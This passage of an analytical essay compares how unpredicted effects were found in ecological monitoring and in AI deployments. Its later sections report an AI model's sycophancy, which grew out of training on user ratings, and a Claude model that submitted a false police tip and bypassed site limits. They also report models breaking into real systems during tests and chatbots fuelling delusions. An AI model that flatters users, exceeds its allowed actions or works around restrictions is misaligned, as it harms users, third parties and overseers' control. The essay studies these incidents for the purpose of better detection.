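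In July 1963, scientists studying how water and nutrients move through Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, collected their first rain sample. It had a pH of 3.7, making it at least 20 times as acidic as unpolluted rain, which has a pH of roughly 5 to 5.6. Because there was no earlier record, the scientists could not tell whether the acidity was new. By the early 1970s, Gene Likens, one of the scientists in charge, and his colleagues had linked the sulphate in the rain to sulphur dioxide emissions, partly with data from an experiment on cutting down trees. Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues (2010) recall in *Improved probability of detection of ecological “surprises”* that it took decades of monitoring to establish the trend, the cause and the ecological effects.

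Devil facial tumour disease is a cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils. A wildlife photographer photographed devils with tumours in 1996, but the pictures could not show whether the population was falling. According to Wintle and colleagues, officials had been counting animals by spotlight from Tasmania's roads since 1975 to monitor threatened species and help regulate hunting. In 2006 researchers compared those counts with the spread of the disease and found that devil numbers had fallen where it had appeared. A study set up specifically to investigate the disease would have struggled to find uninfected populations for comparison, because the disease was spreading so fast.

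White-nose syndrome, a disease that has killed huge numbers of bats in the eastern United States, was discovered in a similar way. A caver photographed bats with white muzzles in New York in February 2006, about a year before biologists recognised the disease, and property owners reported sick or dead bats. Wildlife agencies were already tracking threatened bat species and had counted other bats at the same time. Wintle and colleagues credit those counts with revealing how large and how fast the decline was. They also claim that existing data sped up the response to both diseases, based on what people involved told them. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how long the response would have taken without the data.

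Wider changes like this can mislead people who monitor a project. A wind farm operator in New York who counted fewer live bats in 2008 than in 2005 could easily have blamed the turbines for a decline caused by the disease.

### Who noticed, and what confirmed it

| Case | Forecast beforehand | Who noticed | What confirmed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats at Mountaineer | Little harm to birds | Maintenance workers | A new study designed for bats | About a year from construction to discovery, and another to confirmation |
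| Mercury at La Grande | No formal assessment | The company, after reports from other reservoirs | Fish samples from before and after filling | Two to four years after filling |
| Oil sands contamination | No assessment of the first mine | People who suspected the mines, then university scientists | One year of snow and water samples | About 40 years after the first mine |
| Acid rain | None | Scientists studying nutrients | Continued sampling at the same forest | About ten years from the first sample to a link with emissions |
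| Devil facial tumour disease | None | A wildlife photographer | Roadside counts begun in 1975 | Ten years from the first photographs to the analysis |
| White-nose syndrome | None | A caver and property owners | Counts made for threatened species | About a year from the first photograph to recognition |

Wintle and colleagues describe a pattern in which a chance observation raises a suspicion and long-running data then corroborate it. Both diseases fit this pattern, as does another of their examples, the decline of North American grassland birds. People had reported the decline anecdotally, and decades of records from a national bird survey confirmed it. But Wintle and colleagues chose these examples to show what open-ended monitoring can do, so it isn't surprising that they fit.

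The other cases fit the pattern less well. At Mountaineer, a chance observation raised the suspicion, but there were no long-running data on bats, so researchers had to start a new study. At La Grande, the company was deliberately looking for mercury. Near the oil sands, the long-running programme did not settle the question, but a short study with better comparisons did. Hubbard Brook fits only in part, because the scientists' own planned sampling produced the surprise and the long record did not yet exist.

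The cases divide more clearly by whether a passer-by could see the effect. Dead bats, tumours on a devil's face and white fungus on a bat's muzzle are all visible, and in each case someone with no duty to look for the problem saw it first. Mercury, acidity and traces of oil compounds are invisible at the levels that matter, and in each case measurements provided the proof. With only six cases this could be a coincidence, but people are obviously more likely to notice an effect they can see. Relying on reports from staff and the public will therefore work much better for visible effects than for those that have to be measured.

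Like the audits, these cases include only effects that somebody eventually noticed, and the undetected ones are probably more often of the invisible kind.

The worst effects at the 40 clinics could be hard to see, because a patient who holds something back because of the microphone leaves no evidence as visible as a dead animal. Suppose a nurse at one clinic has the impression that patients rarely mention drinking any more. Before the launch, doctors recorded heavy drinking in 4% of visits, and the figure has since dropped to 3%. At a typical clinic, that means 75 cases a month instead of 100, which the nurse might attribute to a quiet month. Across all 40 clinics, it means 3,000 instead of 4,000, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

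The nurse makes the discovery, and the old records support it only because doctors happened to record drinking in a form that someone can count. The cause would still be unclear, because the software now drafts the notes and may be leaving out drinking even though patients mention it as often as before.

### Long studies and parallel studies

Lindenmayer and colleagues looked for ways to make surprises easier to detect. They drew seven lessons from four research programmes they lead: Hubbard Brook, a boreal forest in the Yukon, wet forests in the Australian state of Victoria, and a grassland in northern California. Each had run for more than 25 years. Their lessons are to continue studies for a long time, run several kinds of study in the same place, start from good questions and a model of the ecosystem, know the earlier literature, design experiments well, spend time in the field, and act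 quickly after a major disturbance such as a fire.

Lindenmayer and colleagues argue for long studies partly because some changes are slow. In one California grassland, species that were rare in the early years later became abundant, and the researchers' first models captured only part of how the grassland worked. Long experience also helps people recognise when something is odd. Lindenmayer and colleagues sketch a hypothetical curve on which surprises become more common after seven to ten years of work, but they based it on their own experience rather than a count of surprises.

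The curve is hard to test with four programmes that all survived and all produced surprises. Lindenmayer and colleagues did not compare them with short studies, or with long ones that found nothing. A 25-year study should turn up more surprises than a one-year study simply because it has 25 times as long to find them. Someone with a fixed budget needs to know how it compares with 25 one-year studies in different places, which cannot be learned from these four programmes. Several of the surprises described above came early. The acid rain was in the first sample, and the dead bats were found about a year after construction. The mercury at La Grande is better evidence for monitoring over many years, because levels in predatory fish did not peak until 7 to 14 years after the flooding.

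The lesson about parallel studies has firmer support because the cases show how such studies led to discoveries. At Hubbard Brook, one group measured the chemistry of the streams and another measured the trees. The trees had stopped growing and the forest had begun to decline. The scientists had to combine the two sets of results to work out that decades of acid rain had washed calcium and other nutrients out of the soil. In Victoria, some researchers studied how marsupials use hollow trees while others studied the vegetation, and together they found that the forest held more carbon per hectare than any other forest then measured. Both discoveries required two groups to work in the same place and compare results, without anyone needing to guess the answer in advance.

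Parallel work can also reveal causes that specialists would rule out. In the Yukon, researchers studying snowshoe hares found that predators caused 82% of deaths in the first two weeks of life. Red squirrels and ground squirrels, which ecologists usually think of as plant-eaters, were responsible for at least 58% of those killings. A study that looked only at the hare's known predators would have left most of these killings unexplained.

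Lindenmayer and colleagues warn that researchers who never question their preconceptions may find only what they are looking for. One inexpensive remedy they suggest is to store samples that later researchers can use to answer new questions. Scientists at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, have compared the radioactivity of recent crops with that of crops archived long ago. The clinics could similarly keep the software's first drafts alongside the notes that doctors signed, as far as privacy rules allow. If someone later suspected that the software was leaving out patients' drinking, they could check the drafts to see whether the software had omitted it or the doctors had deleted it.

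## The record of adaptive management

Nobody had planned for maintenance crews to find dead bats at Mountaineer, or for a photographer to find sick devils in Tasmania. Adaptive management, Holling's method of using management decisions as tests, is an attempt to plan for surprises. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who developed it with Holling, then worked out the mathematics for fish and wildlife. Researchers have widely recommended the method since, but few organisations have done what Holling and Walters described.

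### Rival models and deliberate tests

*Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (Walters 1986) divides adaptive management into four tasks. Managers first agree on what they want, what they can do and which factors to consider. Next they write down how they think the system behaves, as models clear enough to reveal errors. They then look for other models that fit the same past data but make different predictions. Finally, they choose a policy that keeps the harvest going and helps show which model is right. They monitor the results, revise the models and choose again.

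His opening example is the sockeye salmon of Canada's Fraser River. Records from 1939 to 1973 show how many fish spawned and how many offspring were available to catch four years later. In these records, offspring rose roughly in proportion to spawners, so it made sense to let more fish spawn. Nobody knew how many more, because many curves fitted the records and differed only beyond the range of spawner numbers that managers had tried. Offspring might level off as spawners increased, or they might peak and then decline, perhaps because disease spreads on crowded spawning grounds.

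In an exercise for students, Walters gives a formula for each curve, with spawners (S) and offspring (R) in millions. As spawners increase, offspring level off under R = S / (0.1237 + 0.1025S) and eventually decline under R = S × e^(1.96 − 0.44S). Chance typically moves each year's result by about 30%. The last column below shows how many years of results are needed for the gap between the curves to reach twice the standard error (the typical chance error) of the average.

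| Spawners (millions) | Offspring if numbers level off | Offspring if crowding does harm | Years of results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | About 320 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | About 340 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | About 9 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.9 | About 2 |

A manager who kept to 2 million spawners would need more than three centuries to find out which curve was right. Cautious management can keep a system in the range where rival models make similar predictions, which is the main argument for deliberate experiments.

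When Walters and a colleague proposed letting more salmon spawn, some biologists objected that fishermen would protest at the lost catch. They also thought basic research could settle the question without disturbing the fishery. Walters answered that small studies cannot reveal effects, such as disease outbreaks, that appear only in large populations. He took the objection about the fishermen more seriously, and his own formulas support it. The catch is the offspring minus the fish left to spawn. With 1.6 million spawners, it would be within about 4% of the best possible whichever curve was right. If crowding does harm, testing at 3 million would reduce the catch by about a third in every year of the test. On these figures, the gains from the experiment could take decades to make up for the lost catch, so a manager could reasonably decline to run it.

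Adaptive management has a passive form and an active form. In the passive form, managers act on their best current model and correct it as results arrive. In the active form, they also choose some actions to learn from them. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, accept both forms and consider the passive one the logical choice where more information would hardly improve decisions. They warn that a project with neither a model nor several sites to compare risks becoming trial and error.

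### How often anyone has done it

By 2007 there had been more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) judged most of them failures because nobody carried out an experiment. In the handful of cases where someone did, the monitoring had serious problems. He gives three main reasons: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and too few people would do the hard work of leading such a programme. Walters helped to invent the method, so he had no obvious motive to disparage it. But his test of success is strict, since a sound passive programme, which learns without running experiments, would fail it.

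Westgate and colleagues made a more systematic count by searching the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, in October 2011 and narrowing the results in stages.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Articles that discussed adaptive management | 6,962 |
| Articles in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasised it in the title, abstract or keywords | 316 |
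| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with an explicit model | 13 |

Westgate and colleagues checked the remaining 13 projects against six criteria: stated goals, at least two options, a rigorous way to interpret the system's response, action, regular monitoring, and a change of practice in light of the results. The projects, which included duck hunting in the United States and rare birds in New Zealand, varied widely in how many criteria they met. Nine monitored at fixed intervals. In their abstract, Westgate and colleagues say that only these 13 projects had published monitoring data, but in their results they report 27.

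The review found that fewer than 5% of the 1,336 articles described a real attempt at adaptive management. Another 58 described projects that were only starting. Most writing about any method discusses it rather than carrying it out, so the 5% figure is not a failure rate. It is more informative that only 13 of the 54 projects claiming to do adaptive management reported comparing their results with a model. The search missed most agency reports and found no fisheries projects, although much of the early work on the method concerned fisheries.

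American agencies have adopted the term "adaptive management" more readily than the practice. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2011) called adaptive management "the tonic of natural resources policy". *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) uses "AM-lite" for the diluted version that agencies often practise. Courts have overturned some of the agencies' plans and demanded better analysis, to give the promised learning a reasonable chance of happening. But American law gives agencies wide discretion, which limits what judges can do. It also calls for a final decision that the public can examine, whereas adaptive management requires the freedom to keep changing the decision.

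### Experimental floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, is one of the 13 projects. After the dam began holding back the river in 1963, the water downstream, which had been muddy and had varied in temperature with the seasons, became cold and clear. The annual floods almost disappeared, and sandbars in the Grand Canyon eroded. Rafters camp on these sandbars, and native fish, including the humpback chub, then an endangered species, use the slack water behind them. A 1995 assessment forecast the effects of running the dam differently, and an adaptive management programme followed in 1997.

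*Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reviews what happened next and cites an evaluation that found only about half of the assessment's predictions were correct.

| Change to the river | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller daily swings in flow, from 1996 | Sand from tributaries would build up over several years | The river soon carried new sand away |
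| Short floods, from 1996 | Floods would rebuild the sandbars | They worked only if they came soon after a tributary had delivered sand |
| Steady flows in summer 2000 and in the autumns of 2008 to 2012 | Young chub would benefit | There was no measurable benefit, and young chub grew and survived less well in the autumn tests |
| Warmer water from 2003, because the reservoir was low | The assessment had not anticipated it | More young chub survived, while trout numbers were also low |

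The programme's clearest success was with the sandbars, where it found an error and changed its practice, although the change took ten years. The assessors had assumed that sand would collect on the riverbed until an occasional flood lifted it onto the banks. In 2002, scientists published measurements refuting this and proposed timing the floods to follow deliveries of sand. Managers adopted the new timing as a formal protocol in 2012, and by 2015 it appeared to be working, although plants had taken over some of the camping space.

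The flood of March 2008 allowed far more young rainbow trout to survive than before, a less welcome result. Anglers value these trout just below the dam, but the species is not native, and farther downstream it threatens young chub. Korman and other researchers detected the rise because they were measuring how many trout eggs hatched and how well the young fish survived and grew. Trout were already a concern, so between 2003 and 2005 managers had doubled the daily swings in winter flow to make the eggs less likely to survive. Targeted monitoring caught this surprise because the flood changed a quantity that researchers already measured.

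In 2012 managers began two experiments, intended to run until 2020, to continue the floods and manage the trout. One allowed one or two floods a year after the Paria River, a tributary, had delivered sand. The other specified when crews would remove non-native fish from the Grand Canyon. Melis and colleagues still expected more frequent spring floods to produce many trout, some of which would reach the chub's habitat.

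The programme has had more trouble explaining why the chub recovered. The river warmed from 2003, but trout had been declining since 2000, and crews removed trout from 2003 to 2006. By 2009 researchers had observed chub in cool water with few trout, cool water with many trout, and warm water with few trout. They had not seen chub in warm water with many trout, the combination that would show whether warmth alone is enough. Melis and colleagues recommended warming the river on purpose to find out, if the cost and risk were acceptable. The weather alone might never produce the right conditions.

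Warm water has since become a danger itself. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe the threat from smallmouth bass, another non-native fish that could become established below the dam. Research published in 2025 linked the falling reservoir to warmer water and easier passage for such fish. A release of cool water would have protected the chub, but in August 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, refused one. In an email quoted in the Associated Press story *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year* (2026), the bureau cited "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions". According to Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, the river had met scientifically determined thresholds for releases that would benefit the canyon, but the administration decided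 against them.

Officials may have understood what cool water would do and still preferred the electricity. Adaptive management can improve a forecast, but people still have to decide how much fish are worth. Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee action if officials are free to ignore it.

The broader rules for the river are changing too. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026), in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, announced a ten-year framework for Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, and Lake Mead downstream. In *The Colorado River Has a New Plan*, written for the campaign group Grand Canyon Trust, Heyn (2026) argues that the rules leave the canyon's water under the same long-term pressure.

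### Why so many attempts fail

The reasons Walters gives for failure call for different remedies. Agencies can address a shortage of money by funding more monitoring, but if officials will not admit uncertainty, the extra money may only pay for data that nobody uses.

Glen Canyon provides evidence for both explanations. Walters, in *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, blames the programme's ambiguous results on inadequate monitoring and on natural changes that coincided with the tests. *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* judges the programme a failure despite "considerable resources", and mainly blames how Congress and the Interior Department designed it. Kubly and Knowles wrote *Making the Connection from Monitoring and Evaluation to Adjustment* as Bureau of Reclamation staff. They found it especially hard to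 turn results into decisions when the findings conflicted with participants' values or when a change would burden some participants much more than others, and a larger monitoring budget would not remove those conflicts.

Johnson and Pine develop the argument about officials furthest. An official who publishes assumptions and doubts gives critics something to attack, while the benefits of learning may not arrive for years. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so over time their leaders become less inclined to admit uncertainty. On this view, the incentives predictably lead to failure, even if everyone involved is competent and honest.

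The argument is plausible, but Johnson and Pine support it with experience and examples rather than data, and one of their examples complicates it. Since 1995, managers of American duck hunting have compared rival models of the duck population every year and used the results to set hunting rules. Government agencies run that programme too. One difference is that the duck managers face the same decision every year and can adjust it, whereas tests at Glen Canyon are costly, affect a single river and overlap with one another. Johnson and Pine would rule out adaptive management for decisions that do not recur, or where managers have little control over the outcome. Some of the failures may therefore come from applying the method to unsuitable problems.

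Defenders of adaptive management reply that nothing else is clearly better. Westgate and colleagues argue that trial and error looks better only because it hides the uncertainty. Melis and colleagues count the surprises at Glen Canyon as scientific successes, since a correct forecast teaches managers little. This is partly right, but if a wrong forecast always counts as a success, no result could show that a programme had failed. A better test is whether the surprise changed what managers did. The surprise about sandbars did. The surprise about trout did in part, because managers made plans in response but had not yet shown that they could keep trout and chub together. Funding, triggers and independent oversight can make such changes more likely.

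### Effects that none of the models contain

Comparing rival models shows which is best, but all of them may be wrong. The 40 clinics could face this problem when they investigate the fall in recorded heavy drinking from 4% of visits to 3%. Either the software is leaving it out or patients are mentioning it less. To find out, doctors at ten clinics keep the software running for a month but also record drinking by hand on a separate form. Those clinics handle 25,000 visits in that month. The forms should show about 1,000 cases if the software is at fault and about 750 if patients are mentioning drinking less. Chance would typically move either figure by about 30, so the test can distinguish the two explanations.

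Now suppose the forms show only 500 cases. Adaptive managers commonly update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which divides probability among the listed hypotheses according to how well each predicted the result. This would leave them almost certain that patients were holding back, because 750 is much closer to 500 than 1,000 is. Yet a count of 500 would be practically impossible if that were the whole explanation. Perhaps busy doctors are forgetting the form. The clinics would notice the problem only if they also checked whether their best hypothesis predicted the result well enough.

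With that extra check, adaptive management can catch an effect that none of the models include, provided the effect changes something researchers measure. Researchers measured trout and chub, so they could see both respond unexpectedly.

Supporters of adaptive management disagree about how widely to monitor. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) describes the method's observations as "systematic monitoring to detect surprise". IIASA advised managers to expect the unexpected, but told them to collect only data that bore directly on the problems they had chosen, warning that comprehensive surveys often produce nothing but uninterpreted data. Johnson and Pine recommend other methods when people do not know what they don't know. Adaptive management is therefore best at correcting beliefs about known quantities, and an organisation that relies on it still needs some open-ended monitoring.

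Melis and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that scientists and programme members did not widely recognise as plausible. They assume that someone will usually have thought of it but failed to persuade the others. Keeping a record of rejected hypotheses would take little effort and give managers somewhere to start when none of their chosen models fits.

### Staged releases of AI systems

AI developers often release a system in stages, first to a small group and then to more people, so that they can stop if problems appear. Like adaptive management, a staged release lets people learn from real use while limiting the damage from a mistake. Developers can also give different versions to different groups at the same time, which is an advantage over the managers of Glen Canyon Dam, who have only one river to work with.

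Staged releases usually lack a set of rival predictions written down beforehand. Without them, the decision at each stage tends to depend on whether anything has gone badly wrong. OpenAI came closer when it tested its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against an assumption of no change. But both were predictions about rates of misbehaviour, not rival explanations of how people would respond to the model, and OpenAI did not design the release to distinguish between such explanations.

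Suppose the clinic group had started with ten clinics. One manager expects doctors to check the drafts as carefully after six months as in the first week. Another expects them to start trusting the software and sign more drafts unread. Both predict a good first month, so if the group expands after a good first month, it won't have learned which of them is right, just as the salmon managers would learn nothing at 2 million spawners. To find out, the group would have to hold the release at ten clinics for six months. Beforehand, each manager would write down what share of drafts doctors would be signing unedited by the end, and the group would decide what to change if either proved right.

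## How unpredicted effects of AI systems were discovered

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so the company released it to everyone. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people. Most of what the public knows about this and similar cases comes from the companies' own accounts. These are detailed, but each company chose which problems to disclose and how to describe them.

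### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety tests focused on the harm a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people appeared to like the new one. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly raise flattery, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable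 test results than to this unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. Developers train a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

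OpenAI also looked at those ratings in its A/B tests, so it was judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please its raters would do well in both training and the tests. Each rating also covers only one reply, so ratings can miss harm that builds up over a month of compliments, even if the user enjoys each one.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model's flattery was a problem. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions pointed to behaviour problems, even when the A/B results looked good.

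### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models started to complain about poor answers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three faults in the systems that run the models caused the problem. At first the company found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

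*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's dates for two of the faults. One lasted from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August, and the other lasted from 26 August to 5 September. The earlier fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour.

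These bad answers were concentrated among certain users, because once the system had sent someone's request to a wrongly configured server, it tended to send that person's next requests there too. A similar fault at the 40 clinics would spoil 800 of the 100,000 notes a month. If the faulty notes were spread evenly, each clinic would have 20, or about one every working day. If they all came from one clinic, nearly a third of its 2,500 notes would be faulty, and its doctors would complain at once. The error rate for the whole group would be the same in both cases.

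Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules then slowed the investigation by keeping engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that its engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. Anthropic promised to run tests continuously on the live service and to make more use of user feedback.

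Six months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again noticed problems before testing revealed them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days | What Anthropic's earlier checks had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results, much faster |
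| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Nothing, despite code reviews and several kinds of test |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No decline in the tests it ran |

Anthropic had forecast the effect of the first change but misjudged how much users would mind it. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop from the third change, so the company could have measured that effect before release. The bug was harder to catch because many staff were using a different version of the tool from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

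By then, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and others said Anthropic's response to their complaints had left them feeling "gaslit", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said that user reports, particularly specific and reproducible ones, had allowed it to find the problems. It also promised to run broader tests on every change to the tool's instructions and to have more staff use the public version.

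In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed a decline that tests had missed, and Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports from ordinary grumbling. This does not prove that the promises of 2025 had failed, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, and continuous tests of the underlying model would not necessarily have caught them. The complaints proved justified both times, but to judge how far to trust complaints in general, a developer would also need to count the waves of complaints that had no fault behind them.

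### A false tip to the police, and break-ins during tests

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic, not a customer, had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

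Whoever wrote those instructions had clearly thought about what could go wrong on other people's websites, but left out a case very similar to those they listed. The forecasters at Southern Indian Lake made the same kind of mistake with the darker whitefish.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the 81-day delay was in detecting the tip. It was in the police website's records throughout, but it was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. This kept it from misleading them, but also removed the most likely way for someone outside Anthropic to notice it.

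Anthropic disclosed the tip, along with other cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and described their real-world impact as minimal. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make this less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The people affected had no connection with the people running the model, so they had no reason to suspect it and nowhere obvious to complain. The tip came from Anthropic's own work, but a deployed system could cause the same difficulty.

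More serious incidents had come to light that summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

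Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed one incident because the company had overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan identified 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

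The first search failed because Anthropic looked in the wrong place. The second was much broader, but Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed that search, so finding them again is weak evidence that it would find an unfamiliar kind. Planting invented examples among the records would be a better test. Nineteen days after publishing the result, Anthropic discovered the false tip. This is consistent with the September result, because the company considers the tip much less severe, but it shows that the records still held surprises.

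### Delusions and emotional dependence

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a journal editorial that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases, but he suggested a mechanism: the conversation feels like one with a person, even though the user knows it is not.

Cases began to reach the public in spring 2025, mostly through families. In May *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing spiritual truths to them. The article drew partly on a Reddit thread in which a teacher had written about her partner. These accounts are good evidence that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions, but not of how common this is or whether those people would have become ill anyway.

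OpenAI published its first estimates that October. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With around 800 million weekly users, those shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

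The first figure is a count of users with symptoms, so it does not show how many people the product harmed, though many readers took it that way. Psychosis and mania existed before chatbots, and people who have them use popular software too. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times the share of users in OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's figure would therefore be unsurprising even if ChatGPT caused no delusions.

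It would be just as unsurprising if ChatGPT caused a great many delusions. If one user in 100,000 had a delusion in a given week that they would not have had without it, that would be 8,000 people. They would account for only 0.001 percentage points of the 0.07%, which is too little for anyone to pick out from the total.

Finding the cause requires a comparison, and even a randomized trial may not compare the right things. Before the GPT-4o update, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely chose how much to use it. Those who used it more tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, though this may be because lonelier people chose to use it more. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on one person in 100,000.

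The withdrawal of the flattering update made another comparison possible, because the model changed on known dates. A developer already measuring signs of delusion each day could have checked whether they rose after the update and fell after its withdrawal. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance at the time, but their work was not yet part of its release checks. Even good daily measurements might have shown little, because the update lasted only a few days and a delusion may take weeks to develop.

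### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Some testers before release, then users and OpenAI | Two days after full release | OpenAI restored the old version about two days later |
| Claude's faults, 2025 | Users | Complaints from early August, an investigation from late August | Anthropic fixed the first fault 30 days after it began |
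| Claude Code's faults, 2026 | Users | Reports under investigation from early March | Anthropic reversed the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | Anthropic told the police nine days later |
| Fourth break-in during tests | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months | Anthropic published it in September |
| Delusions and dependence | Relatives and users, then journalists | No known starting date | OpenAI published estimates about six months after the first press reports |

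The effects discovered quickly all happened to the person using the product. A programmer whose tool starts losing earlier context notices the same day and has a reason to complain. The false tip and the break-ins affected outsiders, and the company took months to find them in its own records. People with delusions may be the last to see a problem, which is probably why so many of the early accounts came from relatives.

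Frequency could also explain this pattern. The flattery reached an enormous number of people within days, whereas the model sent the police one tip. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, and four of them come from a single company. If the problem is that outsiders have no way to complain, an organisation can give them one, but if the effects are simply rare, it needs to search its records better.

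Some effects are hard for both users and outsiders to see. Researchers in Poland had to compare endoscopy records to find that doctors detected fewer growths without AI after they had started working with it.

### Known risks that nobody had measured

Flattery was a known problem by April 2025. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views back to them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour in five AI assistants, and showed that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written flattering answer to a correct one. This last finding came close to predicting what happened in OpenAI's A/B test.

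OpenAI's staff had also discussed flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But none of the release checks measured it. Although the general risk was well known, the effect was unpredicted in the sense that no assessment had forecast that this update would make the model more flattering.

The other cases were also easier to foresee than the mercury at Southern Indian Lake. Østergaard had described the risk of delusions two years before the press did. Developers had long worried about models reaching systems outside a test, yet the tests ran on the assumption that the internet connection was off. Anthropic was already measuring the quality of Claude's answers in 2025, but its tests were not sensitive enough. The false tip came closest to being a risk nobody had listed, but it resembled several actions the instructions prohibited.

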